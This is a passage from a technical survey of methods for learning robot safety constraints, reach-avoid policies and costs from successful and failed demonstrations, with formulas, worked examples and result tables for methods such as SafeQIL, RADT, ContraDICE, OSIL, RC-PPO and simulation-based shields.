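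Positive-unlabelled learning extends the idea to neural networks. It trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and others that could be positive or negative. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats demonstrated states as positive, meaning safe. The unlabelled states come from a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator, so its paths probably contain both safe and forbidden states.

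A classifier trained to recognise demonstrated states would wrongly reject safe states that the expert merely skipped. Peng and Billard correct for this by assuming that every safe state has the same chance $f$ of carrying a demonstration label. Then

$$P(\text{demonstrated} \mid s) = f \cdot P(\text{safe} \mid s),$$

so a state is probably safe if its score exceeds $0.5f$ instead of 0.5. With $f = 0.4$, the threshold is 0.2. The assumption requires the expert and the policy to distribute their time similarly over the safe region, which is often unrealistic.

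A later version, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024), drops this assumption. Its method labels a state on a higher-reward path as forbidden if the state is farther than a chosen distance from the demonstrations, then trains an ordinary classifier. It stores these states because the classifier can otherwise stop classifying a region as forbidden once the policy has learned to avoid it.

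In a test where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the resulting policy violated the constraint in 0.47% of steps. The learned constraint covered 94% of the forbidden points, but fewer than half of the points it marked were actually forbidden. The distance threshold strongly affects this balance between catching forbidden points and wrongly marking allowed ones. At a threshold of zero, nearly every undemonstrated state on a higher-reward path counts as forbidden.

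The newest of these methods also learns a model of how the system moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from a demonstrated state, randomly change the expert's next few actions and predict the result with the learned model. They keep the change if it raises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V(s_H),$$

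where $V$ estimates the reward still available after the $H$ changed steps. Without $V$, the program could favour a plan that gains a little reward now and ends in a bad position.

If the expert is optimal and both the model and $V$ are exact, any improvement provably violates the constraint during those $H$ steps. The proof sets $V$ to minus infinity in states where no permitted continuation exists, so a plan that merely puts the car on course for the wall doesn't count as an improvement. In practice, the program estimates $V$ from the expert's returns, and the expert never visits such states, so the program could mark some of these plans as violations. This would push the learned constraint from the failure set towards the tube.

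Zhang and colleagues compared their learned constraints with the true obstacles in four simulated mazes. The average overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.707. The main competing method, which also received data from potentially unsafe policies, scored 0.425. But they measured the overlap at zero velocity, where the tube and the failure set nearly coincide, so the score doesn't show which of the two the method learns for a moving robot.

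The constraints were still useful for control. On five simulated robots, policies using them spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation than policies using the main competitor's constraints. For one walking robot, violations fell from about 82 to 15 steps per 1,000, and the reward rose slightly.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A learner can also be pessimistic about unfamiliar states without inferring the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) does this with an algorithm called SafeQIL, which has access to the task reward but receives no information about violations.

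In SafeQIL, a classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The higher this probability, the more familiar the state is, and the more the agent learns from the ordinary task reward there. In unfamiliar states it learns mostly from a penalty of $\log \phi(s)$, which is −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages value estimates for unfamiliar states above a limit based on the most similar demonstrated state. (The published formula selects the least similar state, which is presumably a misprint.) An action that leads back to familiar states can still have a high value, so the agent can learn to recover.

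Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations per task and three seeds. The table gives average reward and safety cost, where a lower cost is better. VICRL, an earlier method, infers a probability distribution over constraints, and the unconstrained agent optimizes only the task reward.

| Task | SafeQIL: reward, cost | VICRL: reward, cost | Unconstrained: reward, cost | Human: reward, cost |
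|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 5.3, 34 | 21.9, 63 | 27.5, 49 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1, 29 | 26.3, 5 | 58.8, 392 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8, 70 | −14.1, 35 | 19.5, 299 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6, 57 | −9.1, 56 | 1.5, 245 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with the unconstrained agent, but it never came close to the human's cost of zero. On both car tasks its reward was negative, so it lost most of its task performance without becoming safe. VICRL was clearly better on the circle task. SafeQIL also trains by acting in the environment, so the agent may commit violations while it learns.

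Safe demonstrations don't show whether a state is unfamiliar because it is dangerous or because the human took another route. SafeQIL penalises unfamiliar states in both cases, which is consistent with its low rewards. In the goal-reaching task, removing this penalty raised the cost from 34 to 45. Removing the training term that raises the value of demonstrated actions lowered the cost to 8 but also lowered the reward to −3.7.

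More demonstrations made most of the tested methods worse, even though they should improve coverage. In the goal-reaching task, with eight times as many demonstrations, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost estimate (the mean plus one standard deviation) rose slightly above that of the unconstrained agent. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that very similar states were paired with conflicting actions.

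## Learning a policy from fixed data without a hand-written reward

SafeQIL needs a task reward and trains by acting in its environment. An offline learner uses a fixed set of recorded runs and doesn't act until training is over. Several recent offline methods need no hand-written reward, or only a simple one.

The simplest offline method is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by maximising

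$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The best-fitting cloned policy takes actions in the same proportions as the data, whatever their outcomes. Suppose the recorded robots met a bystander 100 times, steered around them 90 times and drove into them 10 times. A policy cloned from all of these runs drives into a bystander 10% of the time, so it has an 88% chance of at least one collision in 20 meetings.

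Discarding the failed runs solves this problem but wastes information. Suppose the successful robots passed at 20 centimetres half the time and at a metre the other half, and every collision came from an attempt to pass at 20 centimetres. If the collisions are discarded, both distances look equally good. A robot that ran out of time two metres from its goal also showed how to reach the place where it stopped.

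### Relabelling runs in hindsight

Hindsight relabelling makes use of such a run by pretending that the place where it stopped was the goal all along. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, extend the idea to unsafe regions. Their Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT) is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and it predicts the next action from a prompt and the run so far. The prompt contains a goal, the regions to avoid and a marker $z$, which is 1 if the run stays out of all those regions and 0 if it enters one. The training data comes from a policy that acts at random, and the relabelling has four steps:

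1. Take a recorded run and treat its last state as the goal.
2. Place boxes of random size in the state space, and set $z$ by checking whether the run enters any of them.
3. Copy the run, and keep placing new boxes until $z$ takes the other value.
4. Train on both versions.

When the robot is working, the prompt contains the real goal and the real regions, and $z$ is always 1.

The loss has two parts. Let $k_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ lies outside every box and 0 otherwise, and let hats mark the network's predictions. For one run of length $T$, the loss is

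$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\hat a_t - a_t\|^2 \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_t \Big[k_t\log \hat k_t + (1-k_t)\log(1-\hat k_t)\Big].$$

The first part trains the network to predict the recorded action, and the second to recognise whether it is inside a box. Li and Zitnik set $\alpha$ to 1. (The published formula omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake.)

Including the versions that cross a box in training made a very large difference, even though the model imitates only the versions with $z=1$ when it is in use. With both kinds of version and the marker, a simulated robot arm spent 4.9% of its time steps inside the box it was supposed to avoid. This rose to 61.4% with only the versions that avoided their boxes, and to 62.9% with both kinds but no marker. Removing the boxes from the prompt gave 61.9%, so a model trained without failures was apparently ignoring the boxes. One likely reason is that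 a random action rarely has much to do with where the box is. Also, if no version enters a box, the right answer to "is this state outside?" is always yes, so the model learns nothing from the second part of the loss about where a box begins.

### How well the relabelled policy avoids

For the robot arm, Li and Zitnik collected 2 million steps of random movement. The arm could pass through the box, so the data included violations. The relabelled boxes were at most 0.16 wide, and the tests used boxes up to 0.24 wide without retraining. The strongest competing method, AM-Lag, needs a reward and a cost function, and Li and Zitnik retrained it for every width. In this table, the cost is the share of time steps inside the box:

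| Box width | RADT: cost, arrivals | AM-Lag: cost, arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049, 98.9% | 0.011, 95.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.164, 98.3% | 0.255, 95.5% |
| 0.24 | 0.409, 100% | 0.457, 96.4% |

AM-Lag was clearly better at avoiding the box at the width used to train both methods. RADT did better on larger boxes that weren't in its training data, but at a width of 0.24 it still spent 41% of its steps inside the box. The arrival rates also include runs that went through the box, so they aren't success rates for a reach-avoid task.

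In Li and Zitnik's experiments, the relabelling itself lowered the cost at a width of 0.16, from 0.372 with the simulator's original boxes to 0.049.

They also tested a point moving through a U-shaped maze with circular regions to avoid. For the tests with three or more regions, RADT trained with at most three, while AM-Lag again trained separately for each number. For this maze, Li and Zitnik also reported a stricter test in which entering a region ends the run and counts as a failure:

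| Regions | Cost: RADT, AM-Lag | Arrivals: RADT, AM-Lag | Failures in the strict test: RADT, AM-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5%, 2.5% | 92.8%, 89.3% | 10.3%, 11.3% |
| 3 | 4.5%, 4.5% | 86.8%, 64.5% | 34.0%, 33.7% |
| 5 | 8.8%, 10.1% | 85.3%, 76.0% | 56.0%, 51.3% |
| 7 | 12.7%, 12.7% | 83.2%, 77.7% | 59.1%, 56.3% |

RADT loses most of its advantage on the strict test, which is the relevant one for a reach-avoid objective. With five or more regions, both methods failed more than half the time, though some of these mazes may have had no safe route because the regions were placed randomly. RADT is still useful if the regions change every day, because it matches a retrained competitor without being retrained itself.

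RADT also depends on the environment somewhat more than its training data suggests. Every 100 training steps, Li and Zitnik ran the current model in the simulator, and at the end they kept the version with the lowest cost among those with nearly the highest arrival rate. Someone who can't safely run the robot, or can't measure the cost, would need another way to choose a version.

Relabelling also can't distinguish skill from luck. Suppose the random policy is equally likely to take a safe route or a shortcut, and the shortcut enters an unsafe region half the time. A third of the runs that reach the goal without entering the region will have used the shortcut. A model that copies these proportions will enter the region in one run out of six, although the safe route was always available. Maximum-entropy inference over whole trajectories has a similar flaw.

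Li and Zitnik tested RADT on one problem with random outcomes, a model of 15 genes in the developing mouse heart. Each action switches one gene on or off, and the model then makes 10 random updates. The aim is to reach the gene pattern of a particular type of heart cell. In real cell reprogramming, some intermediate patterns may carry a risk of tumours, which is a reason to avoid them. After training RADT on 60,000 random steps, Li and Zitnik first ran it with nothing to avoid, then set the intermediate pattern it had visited most as the one to avoid.

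Every run reached the goal. From one starting pattern, RADT switched to a longer path that always missed the forbidden pattern, and from another it visited the forbidden pattern less often. In a third case, RADT started in the forbidden pattern, which Li and Zitnik describe as unavoidable, and left it after three steps instead of five. Leaving sooner helps if the risk grows with time spent there, but under a strict reach-avoid objective the run has failed before the first action.

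RADT does not learn which regions are unsafe. It does not use any success or failure labels in the data, so someone has to describe the regions when the robot is in use. This is easy for a construction site but hard when the region is the space a stranger needs to feel comfortable. A constraint inferred from demonstrations could define the regions, but Li and Zitnik don't test that combination.

### Letting failures change values but not actions

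Wang and colleagues use outcome labels in their navigation method. It learns values from both successful runs and collisions, but its policy copies actions only from the successful runs.

Learning values offline has a difficulty of its own. Ordinary Q-learning looks for the best action in the next state, including actions that nobody recorded. If the network overestimates one of these, the robot can't try it and find out. Wang and colleagues therefore use implicit Q-learning, which only evaluates recorded actions. With $D$ as the whole dataset and $D_{\text{success}}$ as the successful part, the three losses are

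$$\begin{aligned}
L_Q &= \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big],\\
L_V &= \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big],\\
L_\pi &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{success}}}\big[e^{\beta (Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\ell$ squares the error and multiplies it by 0.7 if $Q$ is above $V$ and by 0.3 if it is below. This pulls $V$ towards the values of the better recorded actions. For example, if two equally common actions are worth 1 and 0, $V$ is 0.7 instead of their average, 0.5.

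The policy loss is behavioural cloning with a weight on each action. In the bystander example, the collisions lower the value of passing at 20 centimetres, so the successful passes at that distance get less weight. If the advantage $Q-V$ is 1 for passing at a metre and −1 for passing at 20 centimetres, and $\beta=1$, the weights are 2.7 and 0.37, and the policy passes at a metre 88% of the time. Failures can help only if the successful runs contain a safer alternative. If every successful run had passed at 20 centimetres, the policy would have nothing else to copy.

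The method still uses hand-written rewards. The robot receives one value for reaching the goal, another for colliding, and a small reward at each remaining step for getting closer to the goal. The outcome labels are enough to assign the first two, but the progress reward requires measuring the distance to the goal.

Collisions make up 10% of the data but only 1.5% of each batch for the value networks, or about 4 samples out of 256. Wang and colleagues kept this share low so that the robot wouldn't become too cautious. The table gives average results over three simulated rooms:

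| Training method | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, failures for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% | 3.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% | 4.4% |
| Behavioural cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% | 4.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning, all data mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on both failed and successful demonstrations gave worse results than discarding the failures. The exponential weights reduce the influence of bad actions but never reach zero, so the policy trained on both still copied some of those actions.

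The gains from using failures properly are small, though. The collision rates of the two best methods differ by 1.4 percentage points, while their standard deviations are 1.6 and 2.7. The mixed version was also presumably trained on collisions at their full 10% share, so the comparison with it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from protecting the policy and how much from training the value networks on fewer collisions.

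Wang and colleagues also ran the policies on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. In the runs they show, their method reached its goals, while the others hit obstacles or got stuck. They don't report failure rates for these tests.

### Moving towards good runs and away from bad ones

The methods so far either ignore bad behaviour as a target or copy it under a different label. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, push the policy away from it directly. Their method, ContraDICE, compares how often each state and action occurs. Let $d$ be this distribution for the learned policy, $d^G$ for the good runs and $d^B$ for the bad ones. ContraDICE minimises

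$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^B), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d') = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d'(s,a)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

Subtracting a divergence could make the problem unstable, as the squared distance from the failures did for Shiarlis and colleagues. Here the two parts combine neatly. Expanding the logarithms gives

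$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\log d^G - \alpha\log d^B\big).$$

The first sum is convex and the second is linear in $d$, so the whole objective is convex whenever $\alpha\le 1$, that is, whenever the pull towards good behaviour is at least as strong as the push away from bad behaviour. Hoang and colleagues note that convexity doesn't generally hold for other measures of difference.

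For a single choice, we can solve the problem by hand. At $\alpha=0.5$, the best distribution is proportional to $(d^G)^2/d^B$. Suppose the good runs choose the goal 80% of the time and the pit 20%:

- If the bad runs make the same choices, the policy still chooses the goal 80% of the time.
- If the bad runs choose the pit 80% of the time, the policy chooses the goal 98.5% of the time.
- If the bad runs choose at random, the policy chooses the goal 94% of the time.

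The first case is reassuring for accidental failures, because the behaviour they share with the successes does no harm. The random case is stranger, because random choices give no specific evidence that the pit should be avoided. Moving the policy away from them only strengthens the preference already shown in the successful runs.

Labelled runs are scarce, so ContraDICE also uses a large unlabelled set. Let $d^U$ be the distribution over the good and unlabelled runs together. The objective is then equal to

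$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^U) - \mathbb{E}_{d}[\Psi(s,a)], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d^G}{d^U} - \alpha\log\frac{d^B}{d^U}.$$

$\Psi$ serves as the reward, so no one has to write one by hand. Relative to $d^U$, an action that is three times as common in the good runs and half as common in the bad runs gets a reward of about 1.4 at $\alpha=0.5$. Two classifiers estimate these ratios, one trained to distinguish good runs from the rest and the other bad runs. The method then learns a value $Q$ and trains the policy to imitate the good and unlabelled runs, weighting each action by $e^{Q/\beta}$.

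Hoang and colleagues prove that this weight gives the same best policy as the more common $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$ if the policy can fit each state separately. A network that cannot do this will fit high-value states more closely, which could leave it poorly trained in the dangerous ones.

They tested ContraDICE on 18 datasets covering simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each had one good run and 10 or 25 bad ones. The unlabelled set usually combined a full dataset of lower-quality behaviour with 30 or 100 expert runs, though the kitchen tasks had only one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert about 100 on most tasks, the average scores were:

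| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ContraDICE | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE without the bad runs | 78.8 |
| Best other method, using good and unlabelled runs | 56.6 |
| Cloning the unlabelled runs | 26.4 |
| Cloning the one good run | 2.9 |

Using the bad runs raised the score by about 15 points, and by much more on some tasks. In one test where a robot hand moves a ball, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1.

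But the bad runs were mostly clumsy ones from random policies, partly trained policies and imperfect human or cloned behaviour, and the score doesn't count collisions. The results show that undesirable runs can help a learner find the competent behaviour in a mixed dataset, but not that the learner will avoid a rare, catastrophic action that otherwise looks competent.

### Inferring a cost from effective but unsafe runs

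*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) is designed for data in which runs can do the task well but unsafely, as when a driver reaches the destination sooner by running red lights. It uses a small set of "non-preferred" runs, which are all of this kind, and a large unlabelled "union" set of runs that also do the task well but vary in safety. The method does not require anyone to identify safe runs.

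OSIL first learns a cost $\tilde c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Let $C(\tau)$ be the discounted total cost of a trajectory $\tau$. For a non-preferred run $\tau_N$ and a union run $\tau_U$, the main loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}},$$

which falls as the non-preferred run becomes more expensive than the union run. Some union runs are just as dangerous, so individual comparisons can be wrong, but they are right on average. In a task with a series of goals among hazards, the true mean cost was 84 for the non-preferred runs and 39 for the union runs. A second loss encourages similar internal representations for steps from the same run. The main tests used segments of only five steps, which worked better than longer ones and took less computing time.

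OSIL then learns $Q_c$, the expected future cost of each action, and trains the policy with

$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{union}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term trains the policy to copy the union runs, and the second favours actions that lead to lower costs. The weight $\alpha$ changes during training. It is 2.7 times its base value when the policy's actions cost one unit more than the recorded ones, and 0.37 times when they cost one unit less.

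Copying takes the place of a reward because the union runs are all good at the task. Burnwal and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)},$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_U$ is the policy behind the union runs and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage or disadvantage of any action. The bound is loose. At $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of just 0.01 allows a loss of $20\epsilon$. OSIL also minimises the average divergence rather than the maximum, so the policy can differ greatly from the demonstrators in rarely visited states.

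The derivation starts from constrained optimisation with a limit on expected cost, but the limit does not appear in the final loss. This is hard to avoid because the learned cost has no fixed units, so a limit of 25 true violations has no obvious equivalent. The final loss instead trades off copying against caution, and users cannot set a permitted number of violations in advance.

Burnwal and colleagues used 50 non-preferred runs for each of six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards. They report that OSIL improved safety by nearly 2.8 times on average over the best competing method, with no loss of task performance. It was almost as safe as a method given the true rewards and costs. On two of the hazard tasks, replacing the learned cost with the true one raised the reward, which suggests that the learned cost also discouraged some harmless behaviour.

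OSIL is a poor fit for reach-avoid datasets that put collisions and timeouts under one failure label. When the non-preferred set included runs that performed badly at the task, none of the tested methods learned a safe policy. There are many ways to make no progress, such as standing still, circling or driving in the wrong direction, and 50 runs can't cover them all. Someone would first have to separate the collisions from the timeouts, and even the collisions would need to come from runs that were otherwise doing well.

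### What each method needs

| Method | What people supply | What the recordings must contain |
|---|---|---|
| RADT | The goal and the unsafe regions, when the robot is working | Varied movement through the space, with no outcome labels |
| Wang and colleagues' navigation method | Success and collision labels, and a simple reward | Collisions, and successful runs that include safer alternatives |
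| ContraDICE | At least one good run and some bad ones | A large unlabelled set with more good behaviour in it |
| OSIL | Some effective but unsafe runs | A large set of effective runs, some of them fairly safe |

These requirements affect which methods would suit the telepresence data of Shiarlis and colleagues. The labels would suit the navigation method, although 47 successful runs is very little data for a neural network. ContraDICE could use both kinds of run but would lack the unlabelled set it also needs. OSIL would be unsuitable because a robot deliberately driven into a bystander isn't doing its task well. RADT wouldn't need the labels, but someone would have to define the region around each person, which nobody knew how to do.

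### When more of the data is bad

A method shouldn't depend too heavily on the exact mix of runs in its data. In one of the hazard tasks, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 20% of OSIL's non-preferred runs with runs from the union set. OSIL still outperformed the other methods, but its performance declined as they raised the share to 50%. This is a fairly mild error, since the wrong runs only dilute the evidence about danger. Using fewer non-preferred runs, down to five, also made the policy less safe. By contrast, Hoang and colleagues found that ContraDICE still performed well with a single bad run and could benefit from more.

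Adding expert data doesn't always help either. When Li and Zitnik replaced 30% of RADT's random data with expert runs, the arm became better at avoiding large boxes, but at a box width of 0.24 it reached the goal only 79.4% of the time, down from 100%. The experts had taken wide detours, which probably left the arm too little time to reach the goal.

Failures cause a different problem when a method uses demonstrations as a source of goals. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cago, which learns to follow each demonstration in stages. Unlike the offline methods above, Cago trains online, so the agent can practise. It records how far along a demonstration the agent can already get, chooses a goal near that point, and sends the agent there. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations then takes over and explores further.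 With 10 or 20 expert demonstrations per task, Cago outperformed the main competing methods on the hardest tasks of a robot-arm benchmark.

Cago could still take useful goals from the early part of a failed demonstration. The end is more of a problem, because Cago trains its goal predictor to minimise the squared error in predicting each demonstration's last state. Suppose successes and failures look alike at the start, and every failure ends one metre short of the goal. If 30% of the demonstrations fail, the best prediction is 0.3 metres short. Practice wouldn't correct this, because the agent's reward depends only on how close it gets to the goal it receives. The simplest remedy would be to train the goal predictor and the exploring clone only on successful runs, and to use failed runs only for their early goals.

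## Using a learned objective in safe reinforcement learning

The offline methods turn recordings directly into a policy. An engineer can instead give the learned reward, cost or set of unsafe states to a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, which searches for a policy that doesn't have to resemble the recorded behaviour. Some of these algorithms come with guarantees, but the guarantees hold only with respect to the objective the algorithm was given.

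### A limit on the average and a ban

Constrained reinforcement learning usually turns its limit $d$ on the expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ into an adjustable penalty on the expected reward $J_r(\pi)$, by forming the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed price, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price,

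$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a crowd or around it. Driving through has an expected reward of 10 but ends in a collision 20% of the time. Driving around has a reward of 6 and never causes a collision. With a cost of 1 per collision, the best policies are:

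| Rule | Runs through the crowd | Collisions | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 10 |
| At most 5% collisions on average | 25% | 5% | 7 |
| No collisions allowed | 0% | 0% | 6 |

The average limit therefore acts as a budget, and the best policy spends all of it.

The policy in the middle row can be hard to find with the Lagrangian method. The two routes are equally good when $10 - 0.2\lambda = 6$, which gives $\lambda = 20$. The best policy always drives through the crowd when $\lambda$ is below 20 and never does when it is above 20, so $\lambda$ can swing back and forth around that value. Even if collisions average 5% over training, the final policy may collide in 20% of its runs.

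The limit also averages over starting positions. A robot that always crashes from one starting position in twenty, and never from the others, meets a 5% limit. A reach-avoid set doesn't have this problem because it classifies each state separately.

Setting $d = 0$ prohibits all violations, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if violations have zero probability. But then $J_c(\pi) - d$ is never negative, so the update can raise the Lagrange multiplier but never lower it. Collisions early in training can leave the multiplier so high that the robot learns not to move.

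### A learned set as the cost

Each part of the problem can be learned from demonstrations. A reward inferred from successes and failures can replace $r$, and a learned constraint can replace $c$. Classifiers for the target and failure sets can provide the margins for a value function.

That value function can itself serve as the cost. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* does this for a car that must swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 trials, and about 35% of the trajectories in the resulting dataset were collisions. A network learned from this data to estimate the worst safety margin $V(s)$ that the car would reach under good control. The cost is

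$$c(s) = \min\big\{1,\ \max\{0,\ V(s)/\varepsilon\}\big\},$$

so it is zero while the car can still stay safe, and rises to 1 as the predicted violation grows to $\varepsilon$. The safety margin itself came from a formula combining overlap with the obstacle and the stability of the chassis, so this part of the objective was not learned.

All the trained policies avoided the obstacle in every simulated test. With the forward-looking cost, the policy also reached its goal in 100% of runs, compared with 70% when the cost depended only on the current margin. Runs that missed the goal left the road, turned too far or didn't get back to the target. The version that reached the goal in every run adjusted the weight on the cost using the recent excess cost, the accumulated excess and the recent trend. With the simple update above, the policy reached the goal in 90% of runs. There were only ten random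 seeds, so the difference between 90% and 100% could easily be chance.

The learned set may include states that are unsafe for this policy. $V$ is defined for the worst disturbance, but the training rule uses the next state that occurred, so it accounts only for disturbances in the data. The drivers could also brake, whereas the policy controlled only the steering, and a separate controller maintained the speed. The set could therefore include states from which braking is the only escape.

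### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

Many robots should also save energy on the way to the goal. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) defines the problem as minimising the total cost of reaching the goal, on condition that the robot gets there and never enters the failure set. It argues that the usual substitutes, a weighted sum or a limit on energy, can miss the best policy.

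Discounting is one reason. Suppose a robot can hurry to its goal in 20 steps, using 0.5 units of energy per step, or drift there in 200 steps, using 0.025 per step. Drifting uses 5 units in total and hurrying uses 10, so drifting is the right answer. If arrival is worth 100 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted values are:

| Plan | Reward for arriving | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 81.8 | 9.1 |
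| Drift | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

No energy penalty makes drifting the best plan, because drifting is better than hurrying only if the penalty per unit is above 9.9, and better than standing still only if it is below 6.2. Limiting discounted energy to 2.2 doesn't make drifting the best plan either. A robot that hurries in 24% of runs and stands still in the rest meets that limit and earns about 19, more than the 13.4 from always drifting.

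So and colleagues avoid the weights by adding two variables to the state. The flag $y$ is −1 until the robot enters the failure set and 1 from then on. The budget $z$ starts at a chosen amount and falls by the cost of each step. With $l$ as the target margin and $C$ as any positive constant, the robot succeeds if it reaches a state where

$$\max\{\,l(s),\ C y,\ -z\,\} \le 0.$$

The agent succeeds if it reaches its target without ever failing or exceeding its budget. The minimum cost is the lowest starting budget from which it can succeed.

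The RC-PPO algorithm first trains a policy on many different budgets. It then removes the policy's randomness, refines the value function and searches for the smallest budget that still gives a value of at most zero. If an error makes this budget too small, the robot can end up saving energy instead of reaching the goal.

RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. In one task, it swung a pendulum back and forth to build momentum instead of forcing it upright. An extensive search over a standard method's weights found no combination that matched RC-PPO. However, the theory assumes that each action's outcome is certain. The flag also makes failures hard to tell apart, so a policy that stops safely short of the goal can get the same value as one that crashes.

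*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* extends the problem to uncertain outcomes. The user chooses a required success probability $p$, and the feasible set contains every state from which some policy can achieve it. Inside that set, the algorithm minimises cost while keeping the success probability at or above $p$. Outside it, the algorithm ignores cost and tries to raise the success probability.

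For example, suppose one route succeeds 99% of the time at a cost of 10, and another succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 4. The robot should take the second route if $p = 0.9$ and the first if $p = 0.97$. If the most reliable route from its starting point succeeds only 80% of the time, it should take that route regardless of cost.

With equal training, this method reached the goal more often than RC-PPO, 78.5% versus 62.3% of the time for a point robot and 88.7% versus 74.0% for a fixed-wing aircraft. Both tasks were deterministic, so the advantage isn't limited to the problems with randomness that the method was designed for.

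The chosen probability $p$ is a setting to tune and doesn't guarantee a success rate, because the algorithm has no access to the true feasible set and uses its own, uncertified estimate of which states already meet the requirement. The main experiments used $p = 0.5$, but the policies succeeded much more often than that. When reducing cost conflicts with improving success, each update removes the conflicting parts, which tends to push success above the required level. In tests on a hopping robot with noisy actions, the robot barely moved with $p = 0$. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 worked well, and higher ones raised the cost sharply for little extra success.

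### Shields and untrusted advisers

A shield checks each action just before the robot takes it. Hsu and colleagues build one from a learned reach-avoid policy that they treat as an untrusted adviser:

1. Any policy proposes an action.
2. A simulator applies the action and then follows the reach-avoid policy.
3. If the simulated run reaches the target without entering the failure set, the robot takes the proposed action.
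4. Otherwise, the robot takes the action that the reach-avoid policy recommends.

The robot must start in a state from which the reach-avoid policy succeeds in simulation. The shield approves an action only after the simulator has found a successful way to continue from it, and if the shield rejects the action, the robot follows a plan that has already succeeded in simulation. The robot therefore always has a working plan if the simulator is exact. The reach-avoid policy doesn't have to be optimal, because a poor one only makes the shield reject more actions.

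The simulation matters because the learned value function alone is unreliable. Hsu and colleagues measured how often it predicted success when the policy then failed. These false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars, one with a tighter turning circle than the other, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. Given an exact simulator, checking each state by simulation reduces the cars' rates to zero by construction. The checks still wrongly rejected some winnable states, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

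An exact simulator also has to predict what other people will do. In a game where one car tries to reach a target while another tries to catch it, the value function's false-success rate was 23.3%, even though both cars followed their learned policies. A search then started from states where the attacker had won in simulation and tried up to 59,049 action sequences for the defender in each round. In 33% of the sampled states, it found a sequence that stopped the attacker. A shield that relied on the original simulation would have approved all of those states. A robot that simulates a bystander walking straight ahead has the same problem if the bystander turns.

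This kind of shield also doesn't ensure that the system reaches the goal. If the policy keeps driving in circles, the goal stays reachable, so the shield may never intervene. Requiring the simulated run to reach the goal by a fixed deadline would solve this, because the shield would have to take over before time ran out.

### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

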